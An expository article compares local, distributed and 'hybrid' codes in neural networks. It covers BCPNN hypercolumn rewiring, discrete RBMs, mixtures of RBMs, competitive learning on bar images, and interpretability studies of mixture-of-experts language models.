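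Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a network with a single hidden hypercolumn is a mixture model with one component per minicolumn. It should therefore learn prototypes of its input. When there are several hypercolumns, each fits a mixture to its own pixels, and its activities don't depend on those of the others. The hypercolumns affect each other only through the rule that assigns their connections.

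### How each hypercolumn gets its own patch

Each hidden hypercolumn starts with connections to a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels. The network also keeps statistics for the missing connections, called silent connections. These carry no signal, but the network can still compute how informative each one would be.

The measure is the mutual information between pixel $i$ and hypercolumn $j$, which is how much knowing the state of one reveals about the other:

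$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{k} p_{ak}\,w_{ak}$$

Here $p_{ak}$ is the probability that the pixel is in state $a$ (on or off) while minicolumn $k$ is active, and $w_{ak}$ is the weight that connects the two. The network already stores all these values. It divides $I_{ij}$ by the number of hypercolumns that use the pixel. Each hypercolumn then swaps its lowest-scoring active connection for its highest-scoring silent one if the silent one's score is clearly higher.

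For example, a hypercolumn with two minicolumns might be connected to the first and third of the four pixels and have learned to sort the images by the first. The second pixel is always the opposite of the first, so it shares 0.69 units of information with the hypercolumn, even though its connection is silent. The third pixel shares none. The rule therefore silences the connection to the third pixel and activates the one to the second, so the hypercolumn now covers the left half of the image.

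The same process produces compact patches on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels tend to be on together, even though the network's input doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. The patches also move away from the empty border, because pixels that never change carry no information.

Dividing by the number of users spreads the hypercolumns out. A pixel with 0.3 units of information and five users scores 0.06, while one with 0.2 units and two users scores 0.1. But this can't separate two hypercolumns that have both settled on the left half of the four-pixel images. The right-hand pixels share no information with either hypercolumn, so they score zero however few users they have.

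In the 2024 network, each hypercolumn had 78 active connections to the 784 pixels and could make up to 100 swaps after every 500 images. In a network with 400 hypercolumns, the patches had largely stopped moving after 5,000 images, less than a tenth of one pass through the training set.

### Drawing the network at two levels

A figure of BCPNN needs to show each hypercolumn's connection mask as well as the weight images of its minicolumns. *Higgs Boson Classification* (Svedin, Podobas and colleagues, 2021) shows such masks at several stages of training on MNIST. The masks of three hypercolumns started as scattered pixels and ended as compact patches that hardly overlapped.

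The second level shows the minicolumns' weights within one patch. In their 2020 comparison, Ravichandran and colleagues drew nine random minicolumns from each of several random hypercolumns. Each mask was confined to part of the image, and together the masks spanned it, as they would in a distributed code. Within a patch, the minicolumns' weights looked like different lines and strokes, which the researchers interpreted as prototypes of what the patch can contain. They called the representation "hybrid" because the code is distributed across hypercolumns and local within each one.

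A reader who doesn't know the groups would miss this structure. A figure showing a random sample of 60 units from 30 hypercolumns would include only two from each on average. It would show confined strokes that cover the image, much like the figure of an RBM. Readers would usually take this to mean that the code is distributed, which is correct for whole images, but the figure would not show that some of the strokes exclude each other.

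In 2024, Ravichandran and colleagues also looked at the inputs, collecting the test images that produced an activity above 0.9 in each of a few minicolumns. The images for each minicolumn shared a specific feature inside the patch, and this feature differed between minicolumns in the same patch. The researchers now called the code "modular".

### What the activities show

The softmax allows a hypercolumn to divide its activity among many minicolumns, so the local part of the description needs checking. Ravichandran and colleagues did this for a network of 30 hypercolumns with 100 minicolumns each, using the entropy

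$$S = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} y_k\log y_k$$

where $y_k$ is the activity of minicolumn $k$. The entropy is 0 if one minicolumn has all the activity and $\log 100$, or 4.60, if all 100 share it equally. Taking $e^S$ converts it into an effective number of units. On MNIST, the average entropy was 0.250, which corresponds to about 1.3 effective units per hypercolumn.

The same average would result if 36% of the hypercolumns were evenly split between two minicolumns and the rest had a single winner. But few of the recorded activities were intermediate, which suggests that most hypercolumns had a clear winner.

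The equations allow intermediate activities. A likely reason the activities are so close to 0 and 1 is that evidence from many pixels adds up. If each of 78 pixels favours one minicolumn over another by a factor of only 1.1, together they favour it by a factor of about 1,700.

The entropy would also be low if the same minicolumn won every time. The researchers therefore averaged each minicolumn's activity over all the images and computed the entropy of those averages. This usage entropy is high if different minicolumns win for different images.

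| Dataset | Activity entropy | Effective units active per hypercolumn | Usage entropy | Effective units in use per hypercolumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.250 | 1.3 | 4.416 | 83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.646 | 1.9 | 3.770 | 43 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.354 | 1.4 | 3.418 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 1.8 | 3.842 | 47 |

The researchers describe usage as close to uniform on all four datasets. This is accurate for MNIST but overstated for the other three, where the equivalent of more than half the minicolumns in each hypercolumn goes unused.

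For a whole MNIST image, the layer has about 39 effective active units out of 3,000 (1.3%), so the code is sparse and distributed. Two images have similar representations if they activate the same minicolumns in many hypercolumns. On average, two digits of the same class were 3.33 times as similar in the hidden layer as two digits chosen regardless of class, compared with 1.37 times in the raw pixels.

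### What the rewiring contributes

To test the connection rule, Ravichandran and colleagues compared it with random connections and with fixed square patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A linear classifier then learned to name the images from the hidden activities:

| Dataset | Random connections | Fixed squares | Rewired connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
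| SVHN (filtered greyscale) | 76.5% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (filtered colour) | 53.3% | 55.2% | 61.2% |

On MNIST, nearly all the improvement came from having compact patches, since fixed squares did almost as well as learned ones. On the other three datasets, learning the patches helped noticeably more. Rewiring made little difference on data without a spatial layout. On a set of features for detecting malicious software, accuracy was 93.4% with random connections and 93.5% with rewiring, a difference within the variation between runs.

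The MNIST score of 98.6% matches the one reported for a network of 400 hypercolumns, so it isn't from the smaller network whose entropies appear above. The 2020 version, with 30 hypercolumns, reached 98.31% on MNIST and 86.31% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly more than the autoencoder, which was the best of the three other networks compared.

The researchers also varied the number of minicolumns per hypercolumn while keeping the total number of minicolumns constant. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 200 per hypercolumn. Smaller hypercolumns would allow far more combinations, so the number of combinations doesn't seem to limit this network.

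For some data, the distributed part may add little. Svedin and colleagues trained BCPNN to recognise simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson, using 28 measurements of each collision. Raising the number of minicolumns in a single hypercolumn from 30 to 300 improved accuracy by about 5%, whereas adding hypercolumns improved it by less than 1%. Their best result, 69.15% accuracy, came from one hypercolumn with 3,000 minicolumns, which is a mixture model.

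### Is "hybrid" a third kind of code?

Hinton pointed out that whether a code is local or distributed depends on the items it represents, so this architecture can be both without needing a third category. Its code for whole images is distributed, because about 30 minicolumns are active for each image and each minicolumn helps represent many images. Its code for the contents of a single patch is local, because each possible content has its own minicolumn.

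BCPNN's code is better described as a distributed code with multi-valued parts. Each hypercolumn records which of 100 alternatives fills its patch, whereas an on/off unit in an RBM records whether a part is present. *A Reconfigurable Stream-Based FPGA Accelerator for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (Al Hafiz, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes each hypercolumn as encoding an attribute and its minicolumns as encoding mutually exclusive values of that attribute.

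The word "hybrid" is still a useful reminder that the code behaves differently from one with independent parts. If we delete the winning minicolumn, the softmax redistributes its activity among the others, so the hypercolumn represents the next-best stroke instead of showing that one is missing. If two digits overlap, a hypercolumn can only represent one of them or split its activity between them, and neighbouring hypercolumns may represent different digits. Within each patch, the code also keeps one weakness of local codes. Two slightly different slants of the same stroke can activate different minicolumns, and then what a later layer learns about one slant doesn't carry over to the other through that hypercolumn.

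Whole-digit prototypes can also arise from this distributed code. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) added connections among the minicolumns of a BCPNN with 100 hypercolumns and let the activity settle. Projected back to pixels, the settled states looked like typical digits. A thousand test images produced 46 distinct states, or 248 with a stricter criterion for treating two states as the same. Images from different classes sometimes settled into the same state, as when a nine with an open loop became a four. As in the Hopfield networks of McAlister and colleagues, each prototype is represented by a pattern over the whole layer rather than by a single unit.

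### Parallel clusterings

BCPNN runs a separate clustering in each patch. Bengio and colleagues call this general approach multi-clustering, in which several clusterings run side by side or one clustering applies to different parts of the input.

Groups that all receive the whole image need some other way to avoid duplicating each other. In Mozer's iterative competitive learning, the first group learns by ordinary competition. The network then subtracts the winner's weights from the image and passes what remains to the second group.

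Suppose the first group has learned weights of (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) on the four-pixel images. The remainder is (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) for 1010 and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) for 1001. The other two images leave the same two remainders, so a second group with two units can learn them exactly. The groups encode different halves of the image, although both receive input from all four pixels. Their pictures have different backgrounds because the average brightness is subtracted along with the first group's reconstruction, before the second group receives its input.

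### RBMs with multi-valued hidden units

A third way to prevent duplication is to train all the groups to explain the image together. Montúfar and Morton (2013), in *Discrete Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, analyse RBMs in which hidden unit $j$ can take any of $s_j$ values instead of only two. For black-and-white images, the probability of an image is

$$p(v) \propto e^{\sum_i b_i v_i}\,\prod_j\;\sum_{k=1}^{s_j} e^{\sum_i w_{jki}v_i-\theta_{jk}}$$

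where value $k$ of hidden unit $j$ has its own weights $w_{jki}$ and threshold $\theta_{jk}$. Each factor is a mixture of $s_j$ templates, and the model multiplies the mixtures. Given an image, a softmax determines the probabilities of one hidden unit's values, while the different hidden units remain independent. Each multi-valued unit therefore works like a group of competing units.

This family runs continuously from local to distributed codes. With one hidden unit, the model is an ordinary mixture. If every hidden unit has two values, it is the usual binary RBM. The designs below all have 16 joint hidden states and 784 pixels, but their numbers of parameters differ:

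| Hidden units | Joint states | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One with 16 values | 16 | 12,559 |
| One with 8 values and one with 2 | 16 | 7,064 |
| Two with 4 values each | 16 | 5,494 |
| Four with 2 values each | 16 | 3,924 |

The savings make the other models less flexible, because their templates must be built from shared pieces, whereas each of the mixture's 16 templates can be set freely.

Two hidden units that both encoded the left half of the four-pixel images would leave the right half unexplained. Training could make the data more probable by changing one of them. BCPNN's hypercolumns get no training signal to correct such duplication, because each fits only its own pixels.

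Montúfar and Morton give the example of documents in which some topics exclude each other and others mix freely. They argue that penalties for sparse activity in binary RBMs are an indirect way of creating such exclusions. Their results concern what these models can represent. They say it is mostly an open question whether training can find such representations.

### Local above, distributed below

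In 2008, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton reversed the arrangement with an implicit mixture of RBMs, in which whole distributed codes compete. A selector chooses one of several RBMs for each image, which gives a local code for the kind of image, and the hidden units of the chosen RBM together give a distributed description of the image.

An ordinary mixture needs the exact probability that each component gives an image, which is too expensive to compute for a large RBM. Nair and Hinton avoided this by putting all the RBMs into one joint energy function. Let $g_k(v)$ be the unnormalised probability that RBM $k$ gives to image $v$, which is easy to compute. The selector then chooses RBM $k$ with probability

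$$P(k\mid v) = \frac{g_k(v)}{\sum_l g_l(v)}$$

The mixture is implicit because its proportions follow from the energy function and are not separate parameters.

The two levels of pictures should have the reverse of their roles in BCPNN. Averaging the images assigned to one RBM should give a prototype of a whole kind of image, and the weights inside that RBM can show parts of it. The brain modules that Hinton and colleagues imagined in 1986 are organised similarly.

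### One algorithm for both codes

In all these designs, the researcher decides in advance where units compete. Spratling and Johnson object to this requirement and propose an algorithm in which the data determine where competition occurs. Its units compete for individual pixels, as in Spratling's later network that learned bars, so units interfere with each other only if the patterns that trigger them overlap.

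In one experiment, networks of 32 units learned from images of 8 by 8 pixels, each containing three horizontal or vertical bars. With 12 or fewer training images, each image got its own unit, whose weights showed all three bars. With 32 or more images, units learned single bars, and a training image activated three of them. The results were consistent over 25 runs in each case.

The switch occurred when each bar recurred more often in combination with different bars. On average, a bar appears in about two of 12 images but in six of 32. With 24 images chosen so that certain pairs of bars always occurred together, some units learned pairs and others learned single bars. A shortage of units can't explain the switch, because 32 units would have been enough to store 32 whole images, and half the units stayed unused after the network had learned the 16 possible bars.

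This is useful support for the visual rule because only the training images changed, while the architecture and learning rule stayed the same. The receptive field pictures and the number of active units changed together. However, the training images were tiny and artificial, and made of parts that recur exactly.

Spratling and Johnson also stacked two such networks. Units in the lower network each received a quarter of the image and learned short bars. In 70% of runs, the ten units in the upper network learned to recognise the ten patterns that the bars formed. The same image then had a distributed representation in the lower network and a local one in the upper network.

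### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, a modern relative of the mixture of RBMs. Each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. A router that picks 8 of 128 experts can choose among about 1.4 trillion combinations. Inside each chosen expert, many neurons can be active at once.

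Dividing a network into experts could reduce superposition, because features in different experts don't have to share neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, keeping the total size the same. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension. The undivided network had the most superposition but also the lowest reconstruction error, although its advantage in error narrowed as the number of experts grew. Less superposition here means that the directions of features overlap less, not that each feature has its own neuron.

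Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for single-neuron features in 12 language models. They tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often almost as good as 64. Ordinary models did much worse with one neuron, and the gap between them and mixture-of-experts models was larger when the router chose a smaller share of the experts.

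The comparison somewhat favored models with many experts, because the researchers used the best result from any expert in any layer for each concept, which gave these models more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so a neuron can look like a reliable detector of a concept even if the router sends many examples of that concept to other experts. The result is good evidence that experts contain selective neurons, but it doesn't establish that one neuron represents the concept across the whole layer.

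Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. A language model described each expert based on the 20 passages where it had the most effect, and another model used the description to predict which new passages would activate that expert. Most descriptions predicted this well. Many experts seemed to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later found less clear boundaries in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They measured how much each neuron contributed to six models' processing of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

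The specialised neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other types of text. The router tended to favour experts with a disproportionate number of neurons for the current type. Correcting for how often each expert was used weakened this link but didn't eliminate it. An expert is therefore more like a module containing a distributed code than a single unit that stands for one thing.
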